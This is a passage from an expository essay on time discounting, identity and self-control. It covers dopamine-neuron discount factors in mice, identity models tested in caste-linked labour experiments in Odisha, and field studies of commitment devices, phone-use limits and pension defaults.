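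Masset, Tano and colleagues found a similar variety among single dopamine neurons in mice (*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, 2025). In their first task, each of four smells signalled that water would arrive after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They estimated the discount factor of each of 50 neurons from how much its response shrank as the delay grew. The factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. An exponential curve fitted the individual neurons better than a hyperbola did. The table shows the weight that neurons one standard deviation above and below the average would give to each reward.

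| Delay | Patient neuron (γ = 0.77) | Impatient neuron (γ = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 seconds | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 seconds | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 3.75 seconds | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 9.375 seconds | 0.09 | Less than 0.001 |

This variety can help separate a reward's size from its delay. A weak response from one neuron could mean a small reward soon or a large one later. If a second neuron discounts delay at a different rate, the ratio of the two responses changes with the delay but stays the same when the reward doubles. Masset and colleagues used the responses of the whole group to work out roughly when the water was due.

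In the second task, mice watched a virtual corridor move past and got a reward after 7.35 seconds. Of 90 neurons, 53 became significantly more active towards the end and 32 became less active. Different discount factors (γ) can explain both patterns. If the expected value rises from 1 to 1.5 in one step, a neuron with γ = 0.9 signals a prediction error of 0.9 × 1.5 − 1 = +0.35, and one with γ = 0.5 signals 0.5 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.25. As the value keeps growing, the first error becomes more positive and the second more negative.

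Masset and colleagues recorded 43 of the neurons in both tasks. Neurons that discounted delayed rewards less steeply in one task tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.45), which suggests that the discount factor is partly a property of the cell and not only of the task. The correlation is moderate, and the corridor estimates depend on a model of how value rises along the track.

### How exponentials add up to a hyperbola

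Neurons that each discount exponentially can together look hyperbolic. Suppose a brain has discount factors spread evenly from 0 to 1 and gives them equal weight. The average weight on a reward t periods away is

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = [γᵗ⁺¹/(t + 1)]₀¹ = 1/(1 + t).

This is exactly the hyperbola with k = 1. The average falls quickly at first, as the contribution from neurons with low discount factors shrinks, then more slowly once only those with high discount factors still contribute. An uneven mixture can give other hyperbolas. If the density of discount factors is aγᵃ⁻¹, which favours high discount factors when a is above 1, the average is 1/(1 + t/a), so k is 1/a.

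Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built a learner from many small agents with different discount factors and found that the learner as a whole discounted hyperbolically. The discount factors in the mice varied less than factors spread evenly from 0 to 1, which would have a standard deviation of 0.29, so the average of their discount curves would not be an exact hyperbola. But with any spread, the discount rate of the average curve falls as the delay grows.

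This offers an explanation of why people might plan to wait and then change their minds, as Pitis's player did every morning.

The explanation depends on the brain averaging these signals when it chooses, which neither study showed. In the mice, the neurons' discount factors were unrelated to the animals' licking in anticipation of water, the nearest available measure of their own discounting. Masset and colleagues' model uses the different values as information for choosing an action and does not average them. Mohebi and colleagues leave open how the brain decides between time horizons, but suggest that systems with shorter horizons may take over as a reward gets close.

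There may also be less to explain in people, since much of the hyperbolic curve in their choices about money seems to arise because they find the question hard. A fixed average would not explain why the Berkeley subjects' present bias for money barely predicted their present bias for work.

### A signal that reinforces repetition

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal that, unlike those described so far, does not depend on reward. Their mice heard a burst of tones and were rewarded for going to a port on one side if the tones were mostly low and on the other side if they were mostly high.

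Dopamine in the ventral striatum followed the reward prediction error. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, at the back, rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to the reward. This second signal shrank as mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in speed and turning. It was smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice after the same sound. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, although the movement was the same.

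An action prediction error should behave this way. It is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the animal expected to take it. In the value-free model of habit, the error for the chosen action is 1 − H, where H is habit strength.

To test whether the signal drives learning, Greenstreet and colleagues triggered dopamine release on one side of the tail as mice made their choice, on trials where the sound favoured the opposite side. Over the session, the mice became biased towards that opposite side. The stimulation didn't cause this bias directly, since it had no effect on the choice they were making at the time. When it came with the outcome instead, it didn't affect later choices, and the mice neither sought out nor avoided places where they received it. So the dopamine seems to have strengthened the link between sound and movement without acting as a reward.

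Destroying the dopamine neurons that supply the tail made mice learn more slowly and reach lower accuracy. A computer model shows how a signal that ignores reward could help learning. In the model, a learner driven by reward masters the task, and adding the repetition signal speeds this up because once the learner is mostly right, repeating its choices mostly helps. A learner with only the repetition signal never masters the task, because it starts by choosing at random and gets no information about which choices are right. Similarly, switching off neurons in the tail began to have consistent effects in the mice only once they were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

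Other researchers have found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum responds to threats such as puffs of air. Greenstreet and colleagues saw these responses in the same mice and suggest that separate groups of neurons may carry the two signals. The model also predicts that well-practised mice would keep making a choice after its reward lost its value, but the experiments described here did not test that. The stimulation results are still better evidence for value-free learning than such persistence would be, because persistence could have several other causes.

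### From seconds to years

Most of this evidence comes from mice and rats that waited a few seconds for water or sugar, and the same discount factors can't simply apply to human plans. Even a neuron with γ = 0.99 per second, which discounts far more slowly than the average in the mice, would give a reward an hour away a weight of 0.99³⁶⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 million billion. At that rate, the nurse's house would count for practically nothing. People may still value distant goals because they find nearer events rewarding, such as a rising bank balance, or because they imagine the house as though it were close, but these experiments didn't study either.

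Some effects of learning last longer. Greenstreet and colleagues cite work on the matching region in primates, where links between a sight and a movement survived for more than 100 days without reward. Remembering what to do is different from having an aim that can guide new actions. The human scans measured how much people valued snacks and trinkets during a single session. None of these recordings followed an objective held for years, such as saving for a house or being a person who covers for colleagues.

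## Experiments on identity

When a colleague phones in sick and the manager asks who can stay, a nurse may think about overtime pay, her tiredness and the gym. She may also think of herself as someone who covers for colleagues. Economists have modelled that thought as a preference for acting in character, or as a wish to hold a certain belief about herself. Some organisational researchers think she may not compare outcomes at all.

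### A loss for acting out of character

In *Economics and Identity*, Akerlof and Kranton (2000) put identity into the utility function. In their model, people belong to social categories that prescribe how their members should behave, and a person who breaks a prescription loses utility. In their example of gender, the loss is anxiety and discomfort.

Suppose going home is worth 5 to the nurse and staying is worth 2. If she also loses 4 by letting a colleague down, going home is worth only 1, so she stays. This account puts identity on the same scale as money and everything else she values, so the manager could get a nurse without that identity to stay by paying her overtime worth slightly more than 3.

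Understanding Society's *Akerlof and Kranton on identity* (2012) accepts that identities and norms shape behaviour, but questions whether adding "utilities" for them gives an adequate theory of how people act. A utility term for identity can also fit any choice unless researchers find out beforehand which social category a person belongs to and what behaviour that category prescribes.

The term may not be stable either. In *Identity as Self-Image*, Bénabou and Henkel (2025) note that in some versions of the theory, people choose which group to identify with and so, in effect, choose their preferences. A nurse who came to see herself mainly as a mother would then have a different utility function.

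### Acting to find out who one is

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole assume that people don't fully know their own character and infer it partly from what they do. An identity is then a belief about oneself. A person may enjoy holding the belief, or may need it to keep going when work is hard.

Suppose a nurse is equally likely to be devoted or less devoted to her colleagues. Tonight she can feel which she is, but in a year she will remember only whether she stayed. Staying is a loss of 1 if she is devoted and 4 if she is less devoted. Later, being certain that she is devoted would be a gain of 3, and believing there is a 50% chance that she is would be a gain of 1.5.

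If only devoted nurses stay, a nurse who stays will later believe that she is devoted, and that belief is worth 3 to her. This is enough to make the devoted nurse stay, but not the other nurse. If the devoted nurse could remember her own feelings perfectly, even she would go home, because staying would not change what she later believed about herself.

Now suppose that certainty is worth 10. The less devoted nurse would also stay to get it. But if both kinds of nurse stay, staying is no evidence of devotion, and a nurse who stays will be only half certain that she is devoted. That is still worth 5, while going home would show that she isn't devoted, so both stay. Someone who watched them would learn little about how much either cares for her colleagues.

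In this theory, as in Ainslie's account of willpower, an act matters to people as evidence about themselves. In Akerlof and Kranton's theory, by contrast, the nurse suffers for letting a colleague down whatever she later believes about herself. If only that belief matters, she should welcome excuses for not helping, and she may prefer not to know that a colleague needs her.

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this kind of ignorance in 2007 by having people choose between taking $6 and taking $5. When people knew that taking $6 would leave a stranger with $1 and taking $5 would leave the stranger with $5, 74% took the $5. Others didn't know whether the stranger's payments were these or the reverse, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Only 56% clicked, and 87% of those who didn't click took the $6. Anyone willing to give up $1 to get a stranger $4 more should have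 clicked, because the answer could have changed their choice.

Only 32 people could click to reveal the information, but Bénabou and Henkel cite a later analysis of 22 studies with 6,531 participants, in which 40% avoided it. Self-image explains only part of this avoidance. Christine Exley and Judd Kessler ran a version in which the chooser's payment went to a third person, so the chooser had no selfishness to hide. Many people still didn't click. They attributed between 19% and 34% of the avoidance in the original game to self-image.

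People also gave up much of this ignorance for very small amounts of money. Marta Serra-Garcia and Nora Szech gave people an envelope that held either a $10 donation to charity or nothing, and let them choose between donating its contents and taking about $2.50 for themselves. Slightly under half chose without opening the envelope. About 30% left it closed when doing so cost 10 cents, and about 70% left it closed when opening it cost 10 cents.

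A utility function can include a concern for self-image if it covers what people believe about themselves as well as what happens to them. But the strength of that concern in one setting may not predict its strength in another. People tend to accept good news about their intelligence and discount bad news, but Thomas Buser and colleagues found that the strength of a person's bias on one test was not significantly related to its strength on another.

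### What does someone like me do?

James March, who studied organisations, and the political scientist Johan Olsen described a way of deciding without comparing outcomes, which they called the logic of appropriateness. A person asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person she is, and what someone like her does in such a situation. For example, a nurse who sees that the ward is short of staff recalls that she is someone who covers for colleagues, and stays without estimating how guilty she would feel if she went home.

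The size of the overtime payment should make no difference to her unless it changes what kind of situation she thinks she is in. If the manager offered her £500, she might see the request as a deal with the hospital rather than a colleague's need. The account therefore predicts that people will respond strongly to how a request is described and only weakly to the amount offered.

The weakness of explaining choices by identity is that a nurse is also a daughter, a friend and perhaps a union member. We can't predict what she will do unless we know which of these identities she will have in mind. The same difficulty arises when we explain choices by several preference orderings or by a collection of heuristics.

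### Another caste's work

In *Does Identity Affect Labor Supply?* (2021), Suanna Oh tested the influence of identity with real jobs. Oh offered one day's work to 630 male casual labourers in the Indian state of Odisha during the slack farming seasons of 2018 and 2019, when they were finding about two days of paid work a week. The job paid the going wage of 300 rupees for five hours. The men would spend most of that time making paper bags, which has no link to any caste, and 10 to 90 minutes on an extra task in a private space.

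Some of the extra tasks were the traditional work of a particular caste. In a separate survey of 151 men, 72% linked washing clothes to the Dhoba caste, 97% linked mending leather shoes to the Mochi, and 84% linked sweeping latrines to the Hadi. Oh paired these with similar tasks that had little or no caste association, namely washing farming tools, mending grass mats and sweeping animal sheds. Oh used a second survey to rank the seven castes in the experiment. Each labourer then accepted or refused every combination of task and duration, knowing that one would be drawn at random and his answer to it would count.

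Men were as likely to accept tasks associated with their own caste as the paired tasks (about 72%). Compared with the paired tasks, take-up was 23 percentage points lower for tasks associated with higher-ranked castes and 51 points lower for those associated with lower-ranked castes (47 in Oh's 2020 draft). Most of the drop occurred even when the work lasted only ten minutes, so the men seem to have objected more to doing it at all than to how long it took.

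The additional drop for lower-ranked castes' work is the more robust finding. It stays between 23 and 35 points whichever caste Oh leaves out. The drop for higher-ranked castes' work shrinks from 23 points to 6 when the Mochi labourers are left out.

In the survey, 97% of the men had washed clothes at home and 51% had swept a latrine there, so dislike of the tasks or unfamiliarity with them seems unlikely to fully explain their objections. The men apparently found the tasks acceptable in their own homes but objectionable as paid work that belonged to someone else. March would expect this, although Akerlof and Kranton could also say that the prescription covers only paid work.

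The men don't seem to have exaggerated their objections. Of those who had agreed to the job that the draw selected, only 67% completed it, and they were less likely to do so when the extra task belonged to another caste.

### Would anyone find out?

The labourers may have cared what their neighbours would think. To check this, Oh told men in some villages that a public meeting would discuss their choices, and promised men in other villages that nearly all their choices would stay private. The gaps in take-up differed by less than three percentage points between the two groups. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of ten points or more, but publicity wasn't the main reason for refusing.

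The men's explanations support the same conclusion. For half of the refusals of caste-linked tasks, the men gave only reasons about identity, such as feeling ashamed. For 7%, they gave only reasons about other people's opinions, and for a quarter they gave both. Still, the surveyor heard every answer, and some men may have doubted that their choices would stay private.

Wolff (2025), in *Self-Image, Self-Signaling, and the Socially Adapted Mind*, argues that the self-image people want is really the reputation they want. In everyday life, other people often learn what we do, and our psychology is adapted to that. When an experimenter puts us in an unusually private situation, we still behave as though our reputation were at stake.

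The Odisha results don't refute this, because a man with such a psychology would also refuse in private. Bénabou and Henkel themselves accept that other people's real or imagined judgments shape self-image. The two views could lead to different predictions about a labourer who moves to a city where nobody knows his caste. If he was mainly protecting his reputation, he should become willing to do the work as he learns that refusing brings no benefit. If he cares about his self-image for its own sake, he should keep refusing, at least until that self-image changes.

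### A very high price or no price

In a second experiment, Oh hired 106 other men from two castes to make paper bags, then offered them a chance to spend part of the day on a different task. The bonus for switching ranged from zero to 3,000 rupees, ten times the daily wage and close to a month's earnings in the slack season. Even for the largest bonus, 43% refused ten minutes of work associated with another caste. But 15% also refused the paired tasks for that bonus, so caste explains about 28 of the 43 percentage points. The American Economic Association's summary of the published article, *Social identity and labor market decisions* (2023), gives the 43% figure as almost half.

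A utility function can account for these men's choices if the loss from doing the work is worth more than 3,000 rupees to them. But if that loss varied gradually from person to person, many men should have accepted only at intermediate bonuses. Instead, most either accepted for 30 rupees or less or refused every bonus, and only about a fifth accepted but required more than 30 rupees. When surveyors asked about even larger sums, 99% said they would still refuse, although no real money was at stake in their answers.

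A rule against the work or incommensurable values would explain this pattern, but Bénabou and Tirole offer another explanation. If a man takes even thinking about a price as evidence that his caste means little to him, he can protect his self-image by refusing to think about one. He would then behave as though he had no price, even though he refuses because he values that self-image.

The men may also have given up less than it seems. Each man answered many questions, only one of which would count, and Oh calculates that men who refused at least one caste-linked task at every price gave up an average of 252 rupees in expected bonuses, less than a day's wage. Having only one question count makes no difference if a man dreaded the work itself, because it reduces his chances of having to do the work and of getting the bonus equally. But if he felt ashamed just to say yes, he would have suffered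 that shame for certain in return for a small chance of the bonus. Making each man a single offer would remove this problem.

Offering a man larger bonuses could show that he has a price, but not that he has none. If he refused 30,000 rupees, he might still accept more. We would learn more by paying him to accept a small chance of having to do the work. Suppose his loss from ten minutes of the work is equivalent to 6,000 rupees. If he is roughly neutral towards risk, a 1 in 1,000 chance of having to do it should bother him about as much as losing 6 rupees, so he should accept that risk for 10 rupees. If he refuses however small the chance, he violates the continuity axiom, and no finite loss can describe his choices. If he accepts larger risks for larger payments, he is making a trade-off. If he accepts any risk below some fixed level, whatever the payment, he is probably following a rule.

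An experimenter could also cover the bonus with a flap and charge one rupee to lift it. A man who might accept a large enough sum has a reason to pay, while a man with a firm rule does not. A man protecting his self-image might even pay to keep the flap closed.

### Bets on one's own team

*What soccer fans can teach us*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes an experiment on identity among football fans. Kwabena Donkor and colleagues gave about 2,400 people in Kenya and the United Kingdom money to bet on English Premier League matches in the 2021–22 season. Most were long-standing supporters of one team. They bet 20% more on their own team and rated its chance of winning 10–18% higher than other teams' chances, even when they had seen professional forecasts that suggested otherwise.

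Fans also valued winnings from bets unrelated to their team 17–27% less than winnings from bets on their team. The discount reached 47% for supporters of teams that were doing badly.

In the researchers' simulations, distorted beliefs explained up to 44% of the difference in betting, and preferences explained the rest. An economist who assumed that fans believed the professional odds would mistake some of their optimism for loyalty. The part due to preferences fits Akerlof and Kranton's model well because fans give up a limited amount of money to act like loyal fans. But they were betting the researchers' money, and supporting a football club constrains most people less than caste does in rural Odisha.

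### Reminders with little effect

Many experiments leave people's options unchanged and only remind them of an identity. In a 2011 study, Christopher Bryan and colleagues asked people before two elections either how important it was "to be a voter" or how important it was "to vote". Turnout was 11 to 14 percentage points higher among those who read the "voter" version. That is a very large effect for such a small change in wording, and the two samples together included only about 300 people.

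Alan Gerber and colleagues repeated the comparison in a much larger experiment during the 2014 primary elections and reported in 2016 that the difference was approximately zero. A shorter, ordinary message encouraging people to vote worked better than either version. Bryan and colleagues objected that the study used less prominent elections and contacted many people too early. Gerber's group then tried more prominent elections and again found no effect. In 2019 Bryan and two colleagues reanalysed replication data from the dispute and argued that the wording did work, but that design and analysis choices had hidden its effect. The wording may have some influence in the right conditions, but the large experiments do not support a gain of 11 points.

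A study of bankers has led to a similar dispute. In 2014 Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal had 128 employees of a large international bank toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with $20 for each winning toss. Honest reports would average 50% wins, but employees who had first answered questions about their jobs reported 58%, compared with 52% for those who had answered questions about everyday life.

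Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated this experiment in 2019 with more than 700 bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, and found no significant increase in dishonesty. Cohn and colleagues replied that many banks had declined to take part, so those that agreed may have been unusually honest. Rahwan and colleagues thought that banks might have different cultures. In either case, the original result doesn't show that thinking about their profession makes bankers in general less honest.

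These failures are evidence about reminders of identity more than about identity itself. A labourer in Odisha didn't need a survey question to remind him of his caste, and Oh varied whether the work suited that caste. For the same reason, a manager will probably affect the nurse less by calling her "a team player" than by asking her to leave a colleague alone on the ward.

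## Field experiments on self-control and commitment

Reminding the nurse of her identity may not get her to the gym, but she can make skipping it expensive. On Monday, she could give a friend £50 that she gets back only if she goes on Thursday. This is a commitment device, an arrangement people use to restrict or penalise their own later choices.

A nurse who maximises a single utility function should turn this deal down. If she would go anyway, she only gets her own money back. If something better comes up on Thursday, such as rest after a shift that overran, she must either go regardless or lose the £50. But a nurse who foresees her own present bias can gain from the deal. Economists therefore treat willingness to bind oneself as evidence of two conflicting objectives, one for planning and one for acting. This inference is safe only if nobody else is involved, since locking money away also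 protects it from relatives.

### Fruit next week, chocolate today

People can also reveal such a conflict by changing their minds. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose between fruit and unhealthy snacks, such as chocolate bars and crisps, for a set time a week later. When that time came, the researchers said they had no record of the first choice and let everyone choose again. They visited either just after lunch, when people were full, or late in the afternoon, when they were hungry.

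| When choosing ahead | When eating | Planned to have fruit | Of these, switched to an unhealthy snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% |
| Full | Hungry | 44% | 82% |
| Hungry | Full | 56% | 69% |
| Full | Full | 74% | 62% |

About half the employees planned to have fruit, and about 70% of those switched to something else. Only about 5% of the others switched to fruit. Random changes of mind would have produced similar numbers of switches in each direction. Misjudged hunger doesn't fully explain the switching either, because many people switched even when they were equally hungry both times.

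Present bias can explain the switch even though both snacks arrived at the same moment, because their effects come at different times. In Read and van Leeuwen's example, the healthy snack brings 25 units of benefit at once and 200 later, while the unhealthy one brings 100 at once and 100 later. With β = 0.5, the healthy snack is worth 112.5 a week ahead and the unhealthy one 100. On the day, the healthy snack is worth 125 and the unhealthy one 150.

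Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger offered customers of two grocery delivery programmes the chance to commit to their first order, and reported in 2020 that about half took it. But the customers who changed their orders most were less likely to want to commit, and many of them apparently didn't know that their earlier and later choices conflicted.

### Locked savings and forfeited deposits

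Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer an account that customers couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or savings total they had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so the lock was the main difference. Of 710 customers offered the account, 202 (28%) opened one.

After a year, customers assigned to be offered the lock had increased their savings at the bank by 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group. This difference was about 80% of their initial savings, but the estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. A third group had received a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts. Average savings did not differ significantly between this group and the customers offered the lock, although those offered the lock were 6 percentage points more likely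 to have raised their savings by over a fifth.

The averages combine two very different groups of customers. Half the locked accounts received no deposits after the opening 100 pesos. But 110 accounts with a date goal matured during the year, and the owners of 109 chose to lock the money up again.

If people wanted the lock to help with self-control, those who seemed present-biased should have wanted it more. Women who were impatient about money now but patient about money in six months were 16 percentage points more likely to open an account, though this too was significant only at the 10% level. There was no clear effect for men. The women may also have been protecting money from their families. Ashraf and colleagues doubted that husbands were the main reason, because married women were no more likely than single women to sign up. But *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a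 later analysis by Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances after being offered the account. The lock may have helped these women settle a conflict with their husbands.

That explanation works less well for smoking. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account where they could deposit their own money for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% accepted, but the pass rate among everyone offered the account was 3 percentage points higher than in the control group. If the offer made no difference to those who declined it, it raised the pass rate among those who accepted by about 27 percentage points (3 ÷ 0.11). The effect persisted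 in surprise tests at 12 months, when no money was at stake. Giné and colleagues disclosed that Karlan was president of stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online.

Commitments can also backfire. *When Commitment Fails* describes a savings experiment in which low-income customers chose their own deposit schedule and the penalty for not keeping to it. Average savings rose substantially, but 55% of the customers defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set the penalty too low.

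Someone who only partly understands her own present bias can easily set a penalty too small to change her behavior. If the nurse in the earlier example (effort 7, benefit 8 the next day, β = 0.75) believes her β is 0.85, she expects to value the task at −7 + 6.8 = −0.2 on the day. She sets a penalty of 0.5, which seems more than enough. When the day comes, the task is worth −1 to her, so she skips it and pays the penalty, which leaves her worse off than if she had made no commitment.

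### Paid to go, paid to stay away

All these studies assume that people who accept a restriction want it. *Who Chooses Commitment* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. A consistent maximiser has no reason to take the conditional payment, yet 49% of members chose it, and 64% did when the threshold was 8 visits.

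Carrera and colleagues also offered gym members $80 on condition that they went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the threshold. About half the members who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Someone might have a reason to want either kind of contract, but it is hard to see why she would want both. People who find such offers difficult to value will accept some of each by mistake, and people who feel they ought to agree with the experimenter will do so out of politeness.

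Some members received a record of their past visits and a warning that members of this gym tend to overestimate how often they will go. This made them less likely to accept a contract to go more, which is sensible because a person who knows she may well miss the target also knows she may well lose the $80. A low take-up rate can therefore be a sign of self-knowledge.

A better measure uses ordinary payments per visit. Suppose a member expects to go 8 times, and the gym offers her an extra $1 a visit. For a consistent person, this offer is worth about $8. The extra dollar may tempt her into another visit or two, but she was nearly indifferent about those, so they add little value. If she would give up $12 for the offer, she must value being pushed to go. On average, members valued each additional future visit at between $1.78 and $3.00 beyond the payment. This valuation was unrelated to whether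 they accepted the commitment contracts.

The gym experiment supports the existence of a conflict but undermines the most popular way of detecting it, which is to see whether people choose commitment contracts. Carrera and colleagues estimated an average present-bias parameter (β) of 0.55, although members behaved as if they believed it was 0.84. Randomly assigning members a contract for at least 12 visits raised their attendance by 3.5 visits, but that doesn't show why people sign such contracts, since a perfectly consistent person would also go more often with $80 at stake. The researchers estimated that members who chose the contract were worse off by $18.69 on average, mainly because many missed the target.

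The same doubt applies to the Philippine accounts, which a bank representative offered at people's homes or businesses. Some of the customers who deposited only the minimum may have signed up to be polite. Politeness less easily explains why nearly everyone whose account matured locked the money up again.

### Two treatments for phone use

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) give the most complete account, because they measured habit and self-control in the same people and included both in one model. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day.

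The bonus treatment measured habit. A randomly chosen quarter of participants were told three weeks in advance that they would earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during a three-week period. During that period, they used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 39%. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that.

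The limit treatment measured self-control. Participants in this group could set a daily limit for each app, which took effect the next day. When they reached the limit, the app closed, and most could get more time only after a delay, if at all. They weren't paid to set limits, but 78% still had limits tight enough to affect their use in the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group used their apps 22 minutes a day (16%) less than people without the feature. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

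The objection to the gym experiment applies less here because these people kept their limits for weeks, whereas someone might accept a single strange contract out of politeness or confusion. Allcott and colleagues also found that people who set tighter limits were more likely to say they wanted to use their phones less. In the gym experiment, accepting a contract was unrelated to other signs of a self-control problem.

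In their model, two things raise use above what a person would otherwise choose. One is a stock of past use, which makes further use more attractive and fades over time. The other is temptation, which adds γ dollars to the value of each hour at the moment of choice but not beforehand. The experiment supplies the numbers in three steps:

- A price of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, so each dollar cuts it by about 22 minutes.
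- The limits cut use by 24 minutes in the first three weeks, which is what a price of $1.09 an hour would do. If the limits removed all temptation, γ is therefore $1.09.
- Judging by how the bonus effect faded, a minute less of use weakens the habit enough to remove another 0.49 minutes in later periods. That reduction weakens the habit further, and so on. In the long run, the 24 minutes become 24.3/(1 − 0.49), or about 48.

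Allcott and colleagues attribute those 48 minutes, 31% of the average participant's use, to self-control problems. About half of that is extrapolated using the model, which predicted that the effect of the limits would grow as habits weakened. Instead, the effect shrank slightly, to 19 minutes by the last week. People may have become less keen on their limits, or habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. The experiment measured the 16% directly, but even that overstates how much time people got back, since roughly half of it went to other apps on the same phone.

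Participants understood that their use was habit-forming, since they predicted quite accurately that the bonus would go on reducing it after the bonus ended. But they hardly took this into account when choosing how much to use. Someone who did would have started cutting down as soon as she heard about the bonus, to make the paid weeks easier. The participants' early response was only 12% of what the model predicts for someone who plans ahead in this way.

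Habit alone would not rule out a single reward function, as long as we count the stock of past use as part of the situation. Temptation is different because the function the person maximises on the day includes γ, while the one she uses to plan does not. That difference remains however we describe the situation on the day.

A single γ would not fit everyone either. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief on the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems contributed less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also note that the participants were volunteers, that surveys guided them through setting their limits, and that short videos have become much more popular since 2020.

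### Enrolled unless they object

Many employers now enrol new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Everyone's options stay the same, so a person with a stable utility function who could fill in a form without effort should save the same amount either way. In practice, the default has a large effect at first. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior*, found that enrolling employees in Afghanistan by default raised participation in a savings account by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% matching contribution did. They attributed this mainly to present bias and the mental effort of comparing savings plans.

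Defaults have less effect when the choice is easy. *Opt-in or Opt-out* (Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter) reports that automatically enrolling low-income employees in Germany's public pension system raised participation by 23 percentage points, but most people opted out.

The effect on savings also shrinks over time. In *Smaller than We Thought*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared about 62,000 people hired in the year after the change with 56,000 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as early research suggested, gives a rise in saving of 2.6% of income, but the full calculation gives 0.6%.

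Part of the gap closed because employees who had to enrol themselves gradually did so and raised their contributions. Many people declined the automatic increases, and across a larger group of 21 firms, only 43% accepted the first one. Others changed jobs before they earned the right to keep their employer's contributions. When people left a firm, they withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts.

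These reasons have different implications for the idea of a single utility function. If people end up saving similar amounts whatever the default, they may have had a fairly stable aim and been slow to act on it. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) supports this reading. Using data from over 100 American plans and a British panel, Choukhmane found large gains in saving after 12 months and much smaller ones after 36. An ordinary life-cycle model, in which people plan their spending and saving over many years, could fit this pattern if people disliked changing their contribution as much as losing about $250.

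The withdrawals are more ambiguous. Choi and colleagues cite a model in which the same present bias that keeps people in the plan makes them spend the money once they can withdraw it. But some people who have just left a job need the money and would withdraw it even without present bias. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know people's plans for the money before they left their jobs.

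### Whose objective counts?

Whether a limit on phone use makes someone better off depends on which of her objectives we use to judge. In the simple version of the phone model, which ignores habits, she values the extra 24 minutes a day negatively when she plans ahead, down to −$1.09 an hour for the last of them, so removing them makes her better off by about 22 cents a day. While she is using the phone, she values the same minutes at up to $1.09 an hour, so removing them makes her worse off by the same amount. We can determine the size of this disagreement from the data, but not which valuation is right.

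Allcott and colleagues side with the planner and want policy to help users follow their own long-run preferences while leaving them as much freedom as possible. One argument for this is that people often side with the planner themselves, as they did when they renewed their locked accounts. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel gave another in 2004. In their model of addiction, cues such as the sight of a cigarette can push the brain into a state in which people choose the drug regardless of what they prefer. Such a choice is a mistake, so it shouldn't count as evidence of what is good for the person. This argument is persuasive for a smoker who has tried for years to quit, but much less so for an office worker who wants a chocolate bar.

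It is also easy to plan virtuous choices for one's future self. Read and van Leeuwen compare their hungry participants to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette, demanding self-control from their future selves that they don't demand now. Among people who were going to be hungry when they ate, 44% planned on fruit if they had just had lunch, but only 22% did if they were hungry while planning. The plans therefore depended partly on how hungry people were when they made them, which makes it harder to favor the plan over the later choice.

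The economist Robert Sugden rejects the idea that beneath a person's changeable choices there is a rational self with consistent preferences that economists can recover. He would judge an arrangement by the opportunities it gives people to get what they want when they want it, whether or not those wants are consistent. On this view, a person who plans to eat fruit and then eats chocolate has changed her mind rather than failed, and both choices are hers. But a smoker who asks for help in quitting wants to have fewer opportunities later, and if we always respect the later want, we have to ignore this earlier one.

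Bernheim and Rangel proposed a more neutral rule in 2009. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the worse one when both are available. Nearly half the Amsterdam employees chose an unhealthy snack both times, so on this evidence that snack was better for them. About 75 of the 200 switched. Their choices caused the dispute, and the rule avoids taking sides by not ranking their options unless there is independent evidence that one of the choices was a mistake.

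Imposing a restriction on people requires much stronger evidence that their later choices are mistakes than offering them an optional one does. Participants in the phone experiment set their own limits and could permanently abandon them, but only about 4% did. Choi and colleagues suggest making retirement savings from earlier jobs harder to withdraw, and cite a model in which the best system makes a large share of people's wealth inaccessible until they retire. That would also bind people who never asked for it, including some who need the money for a good reason.

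## Diaries, sensors and records: behaviour over weeks and decades

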